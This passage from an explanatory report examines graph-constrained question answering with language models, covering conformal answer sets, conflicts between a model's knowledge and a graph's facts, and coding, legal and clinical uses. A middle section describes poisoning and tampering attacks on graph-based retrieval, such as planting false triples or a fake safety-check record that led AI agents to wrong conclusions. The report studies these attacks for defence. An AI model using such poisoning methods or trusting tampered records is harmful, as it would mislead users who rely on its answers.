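and sets S(q) to infinity if there is no such path. The designer chooses a risk level α, the share of questions on which a miss is acceptable. With n calibration questions, the threshold τ is the k-th smallest value of S, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. With 99 calibration questions and α = 0.3, for example, τ is the 70th smallest. For a new question, the system keeps every path with a score of τ or less, and the set contains a path to a correct answer with probability at least 1 − α.

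The proof requires exchangeability, which means swapping the new question with any of the calibration questions would not change the statistics. Random draws from one stable source meet this requirement. The requirement is not met if doctors begin to ask about a new class of drugs, or if a curator deletes triples after calibration.

The guarantee also requires a finite threshold. If the search finds no correct path for 30 or more of the 99 questions, the 70th smallest score is infinite and the system keeps every retrieved path. The guarantee then no longer holds, because keeping every retrieved path cannot restore one that the search missed. Missing triples therefore limit how low the risk level can be set.

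Lin and colleagues report risk levels from 0.3 to 0.8:

| Benchmark | α | Questions with a correct answer in the set | Average number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQSP | 0.3 | 76.8% | 17.8 |
| WebQSP | 0.5 | 61.4% | 7.1 |
| WebQSP | 0.8 | 50.8% | 1.6 |
| CWQ | 0.3 | 76.6% | 24.0 |
| CWQ | 0.5 | 58.8% | 11.4 |
| CWQ | 0.8 | 29.9% | 3.4 |

All of these meet their targets, but with large answer sets. To include a correct answer about three times in four, the system returns around 18 answers per WebQSP question and 24 per CWQ question. An earlier method, UaG, returned almost 99 per WebQSP question at α = 0.3 and missed its target on CWQ at α = 0.5 and below. UaG sets its thresholds one hop at a time, so the entities it keeps at the first hop determine what it can reach at the second. Lin and colleagues show that this dependence violates exchangeability. They avoid the problem by scoring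 whole paths and treating each question as one unit.

The promise applies only to the average over many questions, so the system could miss far more often on one difficult type of question. It requires only one correct answer, so a set with Tasmide but not Brenil would count as a success. To count as correct, a path only has to end at the right entity, as the path through Niall Ferguson's child does.

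A designer could use these sets as the allowed sets for a mask. The condition in Nguyen and colleagues' theorem would then hold for at least 1 − α of questions on average, if the threshold is finite and the questions are exchangeable. The model would still have to pick the right answer from the set, and on the other questions it would need a way to decline to answer.

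## When the graph contradicts the model, contains errors or has been tampered with

A false triple gives a model evidence for a wrong answer, rather than just leaving it without evidence as a missing triple does. Suppose someone adds (Velorin, interacts_with, Orlex) to the graph, by mistake or on purpose. A model that only reads this triple can repeat it or rely on what it learned in training, but a model that has to write a path from the graph has less choice.

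### Changing the answers in the graph

*ClashEval* (2024) tests how models choose between their parametric knowledge and a document that contradicts it. It has 1,200 questions, each with a document that contains the answer. The researchers changed the answer in the document by varying amounts, then asked models each question with and without the document. When a model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o adopted the document's answer 60.8% of the time and Claude Opus 31.3%. When only the document was right, both adopted its answer about 90% of the time.

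Dell'Oro applied this design to graphs in *Measuring Contextual Adherence in LLM-based Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs*, a 2026 master's thesis at the Politecnico di Milano. Dell'Oro took 1,462 questions from WebQSP, each with its own part of Freebase, and replaced the correct answers everywhere they occurred in the graph, at four levels of alteration. For names, a language model proposed a slight change, a significant one and a comical one for the first three levels, and the fourth replaced the name with eight random-looking characters. The example in the model's prompt changes Benjamin Franklin to Thomas Washington, Yi Zhou and "Benjamjam Franklerford". Dell'Oro shifted years and numbers by increasing amounts instead.

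Dell'Oro then ran GCR, RoG and Think-on-Graph (ToG) on the original graphs and on all four altered versions. ToG found no path for 77% of the questions with the small model GPT-4.1-nano, and for 50% with GPT-4.1, so the main comparison covers only GCR and RoG. In both, a fine-tuned Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters proposed the paths, and one of the two GPT models wrote the answer.

Every path GCR wrote existed in the graph, as its trie guarantees. The figure for RoG, which plans a sequence of relations without a mask, was 84%. But only 67% of GCR's paths on the unaltered graphs were correct, meaning that they contained a shortest path from the question's entity to an answer. The rest existed but led elsewhere or took a longer route. RoG's figure for correctness was 49%, although the two are not strictly comparable, because one relation sequence can retrieve many paths and Dell'Oro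 counted the sequence as correct if any of its paths was.

The alterations also affected which paths GCR wrote. Its share of correct paths fell from 67% to 59% when random characters replaced the answers, while RoG's stayed at 49%. GCR's path-writer has to write the altered names, and it apparently left some out because it gave them low probability, whereas RoG's planner writes only relations.

The table shows how GPT-4.1-nano answered when given the paths, as a percentage of all questions. An answer "followed" if it matched the graph and "reverted" if it matched the original answer that Dell'Oro removed. The remaining answers matched neither.

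| Graph | GCR followed | GCR reverted | RoG followed | RoG reverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 87 | – | 80 | – |
| Slight change | 64 | 10 | 50 | 21 |
| Significant change | 52 | 11 | 39 | 20 |
| Comical change | 63 | 10 | 42 | 25 |
| Random characters | 24 | 21 | 7 | 35 |

GCR could revert to the original answer even though its trie contained only altered names, because the trie does not restrict the final model. That model's prompt included a warning that the answer might be "incorrect or incomprehensible to you" and an instruction to rely solely on the paths, but the model still reverted for one question in ten on the slightly altered graphs. If software had also restricted the final answer to names on the paths, the reversion rate would have been zero.

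Most of the failures came from this last step. On the slightly altered graphs, 523 of GCR's answers did not follow the graph, and in 76% of those cases the prompt contained at least one correct path. Better path-finding would have fixed only about a quarter of these failures.

The experiment cannot show that the mask caused GCR's lead over RoG. GCR supplied ten paths for each question and RoG planned three, so the final model may have seen the altered name more often with GCR. A fair test would give both systems the same amount of evidence.

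The evidence for the larger model is also limited, because Dell'Oro ran GPT-4.1 on only 86 questions to save money. On the slightly altered graphs, 60% of its answers followed the graph with GCR and 42% with RoG. On the unaltered graphs, RoG was ahead, 91% to 88%, but the 95% confidence intervals (84% to 97% and 81% to 94%) largely overlap.

Dell'Oro also compared these results with ClashEval's. On questions that GPT-4.1-nano could answer unaided and for which it had a correct path, it adopted the slightly altered answer 72% of the time with GCR and 57% with RoG. ClashEval's figure for GPT-4o is 60.8%, not the 31.3% given in the thesis, which is the figure for Claude Opus. The correct figure falls between the two graph results, so a graph does not clearly make a model more likely to adopt an altered answer than a document does. Determining which questions a model can answer unaided is also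 difficult. When Dell'Oro checked 100 supposedly wrong unaided answers by hand, 44 were right and the answer key was incomplete or mistaken.

### When a model should be free to disagree

A model that can depart from its evidence can correct a false triple or ignore a true one. A strict constraint on the answer prevents both. Which is better depends on how often the graph is wrong when it disagrees with the model.

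Consider only questions on which the graph and the model disagree and one of them is right. Let w be the share of these in which the graph is wrong. Let k be the chance that the model then keeps its own right answer, and m the chance that it misses the right answer when the graph supplies it. A system that always returned the graph's answer would be right in 1 − w of the cases. A free model would be right in w × k + (1 − w) × (1 − m) of them, so freedom helps only if

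w × k > (1 − w) × m

ClashEval's figures for text give k and m for several models. The last column, calculated from k and m, shows the value of w above which the free model does better.

| Model | Keeps its own right answer (k) | Misses the document's right answer (m) | Break-even w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 9.9% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 9.7% | 23% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 15.9% | 40% |

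These are 2024 models, and newer ones will have different values. More importantly, w is a share of disagreements, not of all facts. A graph with errors in 1% of its triples could still be wrong in most of its disagreements with a model that is accurate on the subject. With a company's private records, which the model was not trained on, nearly every disagreement would be the model's mistake, and a constraint would almost always be the better choice.

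*The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (Canedo, 2026) shows that a model's ability to correct errors depends almost entirely on what it already knows. Canedo gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 125 questions with facts from the public graph Wikidata, then replaced each question's facts with those for another question. When the prompt allowed the models to use their own knowledge, their average F1 fell from 0.627 to 0.231. Almost all of the remaining score came from questions a model could already answer without the graph, where F1 was 0.551, compared with 0.006 on the rest.

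When the prompt told the models to use only the supplied facts, F1 fell from 0.579 to 0.005. Canedo attributes the low score to models declining to answer, as a designer would want when the evidence is useless. However, the swapped facts were true but irrelevant, and a false triple that appears to answer the question gives a model no such reason to decline.

*TruthfulRAG* (2025) uses graph paths to make a model follow retrieved facts when they conflict with its memory. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) instead trains models to fall back on their own knowledge when retrieved text is misleading. It reports a gain of 22.89% in tests with false text and no loss when the text was accurate. Either method could be right, depending on w. Neither gives a guarantee, because the model still determines which source the answer follows.

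A mask does not remove the model's influence completely, since the model still ranks the permitted options. How much this helps depends on whether a false triple stands beside the true ones or replaces them. Take the weak model that gives Orlex a probability of 0.50 after "Velorin → interacts_with":

| Next token | No mask | Mask, original graph | Mask, Orlex added | Mask, Orlex in place of Tasmide |
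|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasmide | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Brenil | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Orlex | 0.50 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Others | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the original graph, the mask made Orlex impossible. One false triple is enough to make Orlex more likely than it was with no mask. A model that knew more about Velorin would give Orlex a low probability and could still choose Tasmide in the third case, but in the last case it could not write Tasmide however much it knew.

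### Poisoned documents

Poisoning means inserting false material into a data store to make a system give wrong answers. Many graphs come from documents that software has converted into triples, so an attacker may be able to poison a graph without direct access to it, by adding a document to the collection.

*GraphRAG under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied an attacker who can add text but cannot see the existing documents, the graph or the model. The tests used about 300 questions in each of four areas, including medicine and cybersecurity. PoisonedRAG, an existing attack that plants passages containing a wrong answer, succeeded on 70% to 97% of questions with plain RAG and 58% to 68% with Microsoft's GraphRAG.

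The graph helped in two ways. The model that extracts the triples sometimes left out the false claim, particularly when the same passage contained the true one. The search also favours entities with many links, and a newly invented connection has few. *KEPo* (2026) similarly finds that ordinary poisoned text tends to form isolated fragments of a graph, which rank low in retrieval.

This protection does not hold against an attack designed for a graph. Liang and colleagues targeted relations that several questions depend on, so that one false claim could make many answers wrong. In tests where the attacker knew which entities and relations each question depended on, the attack made GraphRAG give the attacker's chosen answer to 74% to 95% of the questions. KEPo reports that presenting false facts as updates to older ones works better than conventional attacks. When Liang and colleagues left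 the model freer to disagree, by removing an instruction that kept it close to the retrieved material, their attack's success rate fell by only 1 to 6 percentage points.

Attacks succeeded much less often in Yingyan He's 2026 study of British building regulations, *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*. The target was a LightRAG assistant that answers questions such as how wide an escape stair must be. Poisoned text succeeded on 33 of 150 questions and an attack on the relations in the graph succeeded on 22, although Yingyan He had predicted that the graph would be the easier target. An attack counted as successful only if the answer contained the attacker's value and omitted the right one. The models and documents also differ from those of Liang and colleagues, so the lower rates do not show that building regulations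 are inherently safer.

The assistant's wording gave readers little warning that an answer was wrong. Under attack, its accuracy fell by 21.6 points, but the share of its answers in strongly assertive language fell by only 4.3 points. The main score did not capture the full effect of forged notices of amendments to the regulations. All 18 answers in that test repeated the false notice, including many that gave the right value.

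Other attacks are meant to damage the system generally rather than plant a particular answer. *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (2025) describes small edits to the source text that cause the extraction software to split one entity into several unconnected ones. Each edit looks harmless, but together they break the chains that multi-hop questions need. A masked system would treat the damaged graph like any other incomplete graph.

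### Tampering with the graph itself

An attacker who can write to the graph can add false claims directly, bypassing the extraction step. In *Oracle Poisoning*, Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues (2026) tested this on a graph of about 42 million nodes that describes a large body of software and that AI agents query to answer questions about the code. The researchers, several of them from Microsoft, added false records and later removed them. In one case, they added three records describing a safety check that did not exist in the code. When they asked an agent whether the code was protected against a common kind of attack, it found this check in the graph and concluded that the code was protected.

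They then put the same question to nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, 30 times each. The models accepted the false record in all 269 valid answers, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 added caveats in 6 of its 30. But when the researchers asked three of the models for a general security analysis instead of a yes or no, the models accepted the record in between 3% and 55% of answers.

How the record reached the model also mattered. GPT-5.1 rejected it every time it appeared as text in the user's message and accepted it every time it came back from a database query. In designs where a model writes a query and relies on the result, the answer can therefore be false even when the query is valid and the database runs it correctly.

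Models were more sceptical when they recognised something wrong in the content. They rejected crudely named records and accepted examples of plainly insecure code only 0% to 20% of the time. They could not check where a record came from, so they accepted plausible ones.

An attacker can also alter data stored outside the triples. According to *Hop-Decayed Influence* (2026), systems such as GraphRAG often store summaries and search scores beside the graph without separate integrity checks. Someone could alter these to change what the model reads, or where the search goes, without changing any triples.

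### An attack on a constrained system

GCR appears to be the only graph-constrained system that researchers have attacked in this way. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested it in *RAG Safety* alongside RoG and two other retrieval systems, SubgraphRAG and G-retriever. Their attacker could add up to 20 false triples per question, to graphs that averaged about 4,200 triples, but could not delete or change any. The added triples had to use entities and relations already in the graph. The attacker knew the questions but not the right answers, and could not see the system's model, prompts or output.

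| System | WebQSP F1, clean | WebQSP F1, attacked | CWQ F1, clean | CWQ F1, attacked | Attacker's answer ranked first, WebQSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoG | 70.3 | 38.1 | 54.9 | 36.5 | 42.8% |
| GCR | 71.1 | 63.9 | 52.3 | 46.9 | 14.4% |
| SubgraphRAG | 66.9 | 50.2 | 49.7 | 41.8 | 18.9% |
| G-retriever | 52.4 | 46.3 | Not tested | Not tested | 15.0% |

The same number of random false triples barely affected any of the systems. RoG's F1 on WebQSP fell only to 67.4. The planned attack hurt RoG mainly by adding wrong answers to its lists. RoG's precision fell from 74.0 to 34.2, while its recall fell from 76.1 to 63.9.

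GCR lost far less than RoG. Zhao and colleagues suggest that GCR's general-purpose final model protected it, because it could reject suspicious candidates. RoG generated its answers with a model trained on the graph. The mask does not obviously explain the difference, since a trie built from the tampered graph permits the false paths along with the true ones, and every path GCR generated would still have counted as faithful.

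Another of their tests casts doubt on this explanation. When they used GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model that wrote GCR's final answers, for RoG's answering step, RoG's F1 still fell from 56.5 to 36.2, a relative loss of 36% compared with 10% for GCR. A more likely explanation is that GCR's path-writer chooses entities as well as relations. It can pass over an unlikely name, whereas RoG's software retrieves every path that fits the planned relations, including the false ones. The attack may also have been unusually effective against RoG, because Zhao and colleagues used RoG's own planning model to decide where to put the false triples.

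This result is compatible with Dell'Oro's, in which GCR followed false facts more often than RoG did, because the two experiments changed the graph in different ways. Zhao and colleagues left the true triples in place, so GCR's path-writer could still choose them. Dell'Oro replaced the true answer everywhere, so any path to the answer led to a false name. GCR's ten paths then gave the final model more evidence for that name.

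In both experiments, an unrestricted model wrote the final answer. No published attack seems to cover a system that also masks the answer. Such a system would probably do about as well as GCR's path-writer when the attacker only adds triples, and worse when the attacker can replace or delete them, since the final model could no longer fall back on its memory. If an attacker deleted the triple joining Velorin to Tasmide, the system could not mention that interaction.

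### Protecting the graph

A constraint makes the graph's contents more important, so the main defences have to work before the software builds the allowed set. The simplest is to limit who can write to the graph. In the system that Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues studied, agents connected through a shared account that could read and change records. Giving agents read-only access prevents them from changing records, whichever model is in use. It doesn't protect against false documents or a compromised administrator account.

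Any edits that remain possible need review. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues point out that a change to source code normally needs another programmer's approval and leaves a permanent record, while a change to a graph describing the same code may need neither. A log of edits lets someone find and reverse a false one, but agents could already have used it by then. Agents that could see an earlier version of the graph became suspicious of newly created records, but they still accepted changes to existing records in 97% to 100% of answers, because records change all the time in ordinary work.

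Checking a second source worked better. When agents could also search the source code, which contained no trace of the invented safety check, two of three models never accepted the false record and the third accepted it in a quarter of its answers. The test had only ten trials per model, and the contradiction was unusually clear. Even so, a second independent source is useful because an attacker would have to alter both.

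A general warning to treat all outside data as possibly compromised had no measurable effect on the model. Asking it to reconsider its answer critically led it to doubt genuine records exactly as often as false ones.

The remaining option is provenance, a record of where each fact came from. In He's study, one defence withheld text from documents not on an approved list. It stopped the attacks with no measurable loss of accuracy on ordinary questions. Another defence compared each answer with the evidence it cited. Few attacks succeeded against it, largely because it refused to answer 69% to 80% of the questions under attack. Configurations that included it also lost up to 74 points of accuracy when there was no attack. Even a defence that stopped every attack is therefore hard to judge without its refusal rate.

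He's provenance filter removed passages from unapproved documents, but it missed the descriptions of entities and relations that LightRAG had already extracted from those documents, because the descriptions carried no record of their source. In a test that left a genuine amendment off the approved list, the amendment's wording still reached the model for 14 of 16 questions. False text could reach the model the same way. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues propose signing each record cryptographically so that software could detect unauthorised changes, but they have not tested this.

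A mask could enforce such a rule more strictly. If every triple carried a verified source, the software could build the trie only from triples that a named curator had approved, so no unapproved triple could appear in a path. The mask would then guarantee a fact's source as well as its presence in the graph. The curator could still be wrong, and the mask would block a genuine amendment until someone approved it. For building regulations, He recommends admitting even official amendments only through an authenticated and logged process, requiring each answer to state the edition it relies on, and having a person verify any safety-critical value.

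## Where the distinction matters in medicine, law and other expert fields

A hospital that needs a billing code for pneumonia can require the answer to come from an official list. A patient who wants to know whether two drugs are safe together also needs accurate medical facts, but no list contains the answer, which may depend on doses, kidney function and interactions that nobody has recorded.

### What a task requires of a design

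The most important factor is whether someone can list the possible answers in advance. Diagnosis codes, customs tariff codes and the names of licensed drugs are closed vocabularies, so a trie or a database can cover all of them, but nobody can list every useful explanation or recommendation.

The graph also has to be complete and current enough for the question. *Towards LLM-KG Symbiosis for Reducing Factual Hallucinations* (Dolci, Jovanovik and Hose, 2026) distinguishes tasks in which the source contains everything needed for an answer from tasks in which it may not. It points out that researchers often test graph-based methods on the first kind, while general-purpose chatbots frequently face the second. A closed vocabulary does not guarantee a complete source, since a graph could have an entity for every licensed drug and still lack many of the interactions between them.

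The costs of the two possible errors are seldom equal. Let p be the probability that a statement is true, f the cost of making it if it is false, and m the cost of leaving it out if it is true. Making the statement is the better choice if

p × m > (1 − p) × f, or equivalently p > f / (f + m)

If missing a drug interaction is nine times as bad as giving a needless warning, a system should warn whenever the probability of an interaction is above 0.1. If a false billing code is four times as bad as a missing one, the system should assign a code only when the probability that it is correct is above 0.8. A mask gives every unrecorded fact a probability of zero, regardless of which error is worse. This does little harm in billing, but it can be dangerous in a list of drug interactions.

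Some answers, unlike a tariff code, also need qualification. Advice about a dose may be wrong without the words "unless you have kidney disease". Dolci and colleagues similarly distinguish questions that call for fact-checking from those, such as requests for personal recommendations, where a reply should include uncertainty or several viewpoints.

The design also depends on who checks the output. A medical coder with the patient's notes can reject a code that does not fit, but a patient usually cannot tell good advice from bad. A system for patients therefore has to prevent more of the errors itself or pass the question to someone who can judge the answer.

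### Assigning medical codes

Hospitals translate their notes into standard codes for billing, research and public statistics. Every valid code is on an official list, so coding is a natural use for a constraint on output.

Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, measured how often models invent medical codes. They asked three models to find the medical phrases in hospital discharge summaries and give each its code from SNOMED CT, a large vocabulary of clinical terms. Without retrieval, between 19% and 55% of the distinct codes the models gave, depending on the test, did not exist in the specified edition.

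They then added retrieval. For each phrase, software found the five official terms closest in meaning, and the prompt told the model to choose one, though no mask enforced the choice. The table compares this with the most similar test without retrieval. "Overlap" measures how closely the text a model labelled with each code matched the text given that code in the answer key.

| Model | Invented codes, no retrieval | Invented codes, retrieval | Overlap, no retrieval | Overlap, retrieval |
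|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 28.3% | 0% | 5.4% | 11.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.9% | 0.02% | 9.0% | 14.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34.5% | 0.02% | 4.8% | 14.1% |

Retrieval removed almost all the invented codes. GPT-5.2 wrote none and the two Claude models wrote one each. A mask would have blocked those two as well, but it would hardly have changed the overlap scores, which remained low.

Born and colleagues conclude that retrieval hurts recall, which they report as 23% to 25% with retrieval and 32% to 55% without it. The higher figures seem to count phrases that a model found even when it coded them incorrectly, so the overlap scores are probably a better guide. The researchers work for a company that sells a rival coding tool, and they used that tool to revise the answer key. The revision may have lowered the models' accuracy scores, but it does not affect the count of invented codes.

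In another test, Born and colleagues gave the models the exact phrases to code. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 45.3% of the time overall, and 52.4% of the time when its code existed. If a mask had replaced each invented code with a real one, and these replacements had been right as often as the model's other real codes, its accuracy would have risen to 52.4%, and nearly half its codes would still have been wrong.

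Which codes count as valid depends on the list used to build the mask. GPT-5.2 sometimes gave a code from LOINC, a separate vocabulary for laboratory tests. One of these, 787-2, was a correct LOINC code for average red blood cell volume. Without retrieval, 3% to 5% of the distinct codes were real but retired. Others came from extensions to SNOMED CT by organisations such as Britain's National Health Service. A mask built from the active codes in the required edition would block all of these, but one built from every SNOMED CT code ever issued would let the retired and extension codes through.

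Most of the invented codes were easy to catch afterwards, because a SNOMED CT code ends in a check digit calculated from its other digits. A program that deletes codes with a wrong check digit leaves a visible gap for a human coder to fill. With a mask, the model outputs a real code instead, and if that code is wrong, the error is much harder to notice. Where a person reviews every result, deleting bad codes may therefore be safer than preventing them.

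Other studies of retrieval show how much the difficulty of choosing a code varies. *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors* reports a 2025 test in which 33 models chose primary-care codes from a list of search results. Most models invented almost no codes, and 28 of the 33 reached an F1 above 0.8. *Developing an ICD-10 Coding Assistant* (2025) reports an F1 of only 0.305 for a GPT-4 system that searched code descriptions in the much larger ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases.

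Some systems deliberately allow output that isn't on the retrieved list. *Extracting Medical Information From Unstructured Clinical Text Using Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system that retrieves ten candidate codes and has a model choose one. If even the closest candidate is a weak match, the software keeps the code the model originally wrote. This avoids forcing a bad match, but it can let an invented code through.

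### Coding with a mask

Coutinho, Correia and colleagues (2026), in *ICD coding of death certificates with generative language models*, trained a small Llama model on about 675,000 Portuguese death certificates, then masked its output so that it could produce only the official descriptions of ICD-10 codes. It identified the underlying cause of death correctly on 80.6% of the test certificates. A version of the same model that scores every code on a fixed list, the conventional method, reached 81.1%, so the masked model did about as well. Neither version can invent a code, so the experiment does not measure how much a mask improves on unrestricted output.

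Training on so many certificates probably explains most of this accuracy. When Xu and Bouyarmane limited a model's output to a trie of all 74,719 codes in the American version of ICD-10, every output was a valid code but none was correct. They attribute this result to the model's limited ability, because the trie only lets the model attempt the task.

Even after training, the Portuguese system did far better on common causes of death than on rare ones. It was right for 90.7% of tumours but only 44.1% of external causes, such as accidents. Its F1 score, averaged with every code weighted equally, was 20.0%.

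Coutinho and colleagues also tested the model on 71 certificates with codes absent from the main data. It could write the descriptions of these codes without retraining, yet it got only one of the 71 right. Adding a code to the allowed set is quick, but the model also has to learn when to choose it.

Human coders can make up for some of this. Coutinho and colleagues used conformal prediction to produce sets of codes with a target error rate of 10%. For most certificates the set contained a single code, so coders could focus on those with several. The Portuguese health directorate is considering a workflow in which coders approve or change the model's suggestions, and those who tried a prototype were generally satisfied with it.

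Yu (2025), in *Hybrid-Code v2*, distinguishes codes that do not exist from real codes that the patient's notes do not support. The system checks each proposed code against a knowledge base of 1,500 ICD-10 codes, which rules out the first error. It also checks the notes for evidence and for negation, as in "no sign of pneumonia", which reduces the second error but does not eliminate it. The abstract gives a precision of 92% and the introduction 88%, so about one assigned code in ten was wrong. The introduction describes the remaining errors as missing codes rather than incorrect ones, which fits neither figure.

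*Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (2025) found that many of the wrong codes were close relatives of the right ones in the ICD hierarchy. One model's F1 was 35.8 for exact matches and 47.3 when related codes also received credit. Both the right code and its relatives are on the official list, so a mask that allows only listed codes would not prevent these errors.

The same approach works outside medicine. *Trie Constraints and Hierarchy-Aware Semantic Alignment for HS Code Prediction* (2026) proposes a trie that limits a small model to valid customs codes. An importer would still need to check that a valid code describes the goods, because a neighbouring code may carry a different duty.

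### Giving clinical advice

Clinical questions require more judgment from the model. Luo and colleagues tested GCR on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of medical licensing exams. They built the trie from a medical graph but kept the path-writing model they had trained on Freebase. Accuracy rose from 64% to 66% with ChatGPT and from 75% to 79% with GPT-4o-mini. These results are from 2024, and current models have higher baseline accuracy.

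Luo and colleagues contrast these gains with the larger ones on everyday questions. They suggest that language models have more commonsense knowledge than medical knowledge, which makes it easier for them to reason over a graph of everyday facts. This explanation fits the results for ChatGPT, which gained two points in medicine and six on everyday questions, but not those for GPT-4o-mini, which gained four points in medicine and three on everyday questions.

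The form of the questions may also have limited the gains. An exam question typically describes a patient's age, symptoms and test results, and the answer depends on how they fit together. A two-hop path can connect one symptom to one disease, but it cannot show whether a normal blood test outweighs that symptom. KARLA has the same limitation. Its models usually chose the right relation when looking up facts in the biomedical graph PrimeKG, but a lookup does not determine which facts matter for a particular patient.

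Another option is to let the model write freely and then check its answer against a graph. Alber and colleagues tested this in a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, using models trained on data that contained a small amount of medical misinformation. Standard benchmarks did not reveal the problem. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, screening the answers against biomedical knowledge graphs caught 91.9% of the harmful content, with an F1 of 85.7%.

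Those two figures imply a precision of about 80%, so roughly one warning in five was a false alarm. In ordinary use, where harmful answers should be rarer, false alarms would make up a larger share of the warnings. The screen also missed about 8% of the harmful content, so it reduces the risk but does not guarantee that an answer is safe.

A screen of this kind can suit advice better than a mask because it leaves room for explanation. But software that deleted every claim the graph did not support would remove a correct warning about Corvane. Sending such claims to a pharmacist would preserve the warning, but the pharmacist would have to spend time reviewing them.

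### Real citations and unsupported legal claims

Lawyers need to know both that a case exists and that it supports their argument. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested commercial research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that retrieve legal documents before answering. They asked just over 200 questions, some with false premises. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support its claim.

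The legal tools hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of the questions. GPT-4, which had no access to the legal databases, hallucinated on about 43%. Retrieval seems to have helped, but not enough for a lawyer to rely on an answer without reading the sources. The researchers tested 2024 versions of the tools, so the rates may be quite different today.

A trie of real case names would prevent some of these errors and leave others untouched:

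| Error | Would a list of real cases prevent it? |
|---|---|
| The case does not exist | Yes |
| The court decided the opposite | No |
| The quoted passage is from a dissenting judge | No |
| The decision does not bind the court in question | Only if the list is limited to binding decisions |
| A later court overruled the decision | Only if the list is current and excludes overruled cases |

In 1992, the US Supreme Court set a test in *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* for when restrictions on abortion were constitutional. The Court overruled that decision in 2022. An answer that presents the test as current law is wrong, even if the citation is genuine and the quotation is exact.

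A graph could record that one case overrules another, but if software then left overruled cases out of the trie, the model could not cite *Casey* to explain how the law had changed. Courts also sometimes reject one part of a decision and leave the rest in force, which a single "overruled" triple would not show. A graph that recorded each legal point separately would be more useful, but lawyers would have to read the decisions to build it.

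Omissions also matter in law. A brief may cite ten real cases accurately and leave out the one that defeats its argument. A list of permitted citations does not make a model mention any particular case, so better search helps more here than a stricter mask. A sensible way to handle citations is to restrict case names to a current list, show the relevant passage beside the claim and have a lawyer decide whether the passage supports it.

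### Querying a cybersecurity graph

Security analysts use catalogues of software flaws, attack techniques and affected products, in which each entry has its own identifier. To answer many of their questions, such as which attack techniques could exploit a flaw in a certain product, they must follow links between these catalogues. A database query can return every recorded link, but a model given only a few retrieved triples may miss some.

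*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations with Knowledge Graphs* (Harry Li, Gabriel Appleby and colleagues, 2025) describes LinkQ, an open-source system that makes the model query a knowledge graph for facts instead of answering from parametric knowledge. LinkQ outperformed GPT-4 on a standard set of questions but still had trouble with some types.

Two experts also tried LinkQ on a real cybersecurity graph and gave feedback on its limitations and possible uses. Their comments can guide the design but cannot show how often the system misleads an analyst.

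As with any query system, a valid query can still be the wrong one for the question. An empty result is especially risky in cybersecurity because new flaws appear every day. If nobody has yet linked a flaw to an attack technique, an analyst could take the empty result to mean that no attack exists. The system should show when each catalogue was last updated and describe an empty result as "no recorded link".

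### Building and maintaining an expert graph

All these designs need a graph, and many fields do not have a suitable one. *Mitigating Hallucination by Integrating Knowledge Graphs into LLM Inference* (Wagner, Kitzelmann and Boersch, 2025) reviewed nine graph-based methods. Eight put facts from the graph into a prompt, and one returned an entity from the graph as the answer. Most used public graphs such as Freebase or Wikidata. The others needed graphs built for their subjects, which were a car handbook, Chinese folklore and public complaints. Some entities in the car graph were several sentences long, so even an exact match returned a passage that a reader had to interpret.

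Building a graph by hand means choosing its relations, extracting the facts and having experts check them. Language models can extract facts cheaply, but they make many errors. In *GraphMERT*, Belova, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tried to get better results from a much smaller model, with 80 million parameters. It learns from scientific papers and a small expert-checked graph with around 100 or more examples of each relation. During training, the model learns to fill in hidden words in the papers and hidden entities in the graph. It then proposes new triples, each of which a person can trace to a source sentence.

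They compared GraphMERT with Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model 400 times its size, on papers about diabetes:

| Measure | GraphMERT | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy before cleaning | 69.8% | 40.2% |
| Factual accuracy after cleaning | 76.9% | 55.6% |
| Valid use of relations | 68.7% | 43.0% |

GraphMERT did much better, but 76.9% is still low for a graph that will restrict medical answers. If about 77% of triples were sound and errors were independent, both triples would be sound in only 59% of two-hop paths. A mask would allow the other 41% just as readily. Belova and colleagues note that experts can edit and audit the graph further, which a medical system would require.

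Expert time is expensive, so it helps to choose which claims to review. Yi, Minot and Lee (2026), in *GRACE*, break a model's answers into separate claims and link them to trusted documents in a graph. Claims close to the documents count as grounded, and claims that contradict them count as refuted. An expert reviews an uncertain claim only if

priority × (1 − confidence) > cost of review

Suppose the claim that Corvane interacts with Velorin has a priority of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.3, and the threshold for expert review is 0.2. Multiplying the priority by one minus the confidence gives 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, which is above the threshold, so the system sends the claim to an expert. If the confidence were 0.9, the result would be 0.08 and the system would accept its own classification. When an expert confirms a claim, the system adds it to its trusted sources and uses it to assess other claims.

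The priority is higher for claims that could help settle many others and for claims far from established knowledge, but it does not measure harm. A claim that gives the wrong dose could score low on both criteria. A medical version would also need to account for the likely consequences of an error.

Yi and colleagues tested GRACE on 334 questions about 100 research papers on language technology. Accuracy rose from 22.3% to 49.1% over three rounds of review, compared with 33.6% when the model read the full papers. But the reviewer was GPT-4.1, which could consult the full papers when checking each claim. In a smaller test with 15 graduate students, one round of review raised the number of correct answers on 48 questions from 8 (16.67%) to 9 (18.75%), the same gain as with the automated reviewer.

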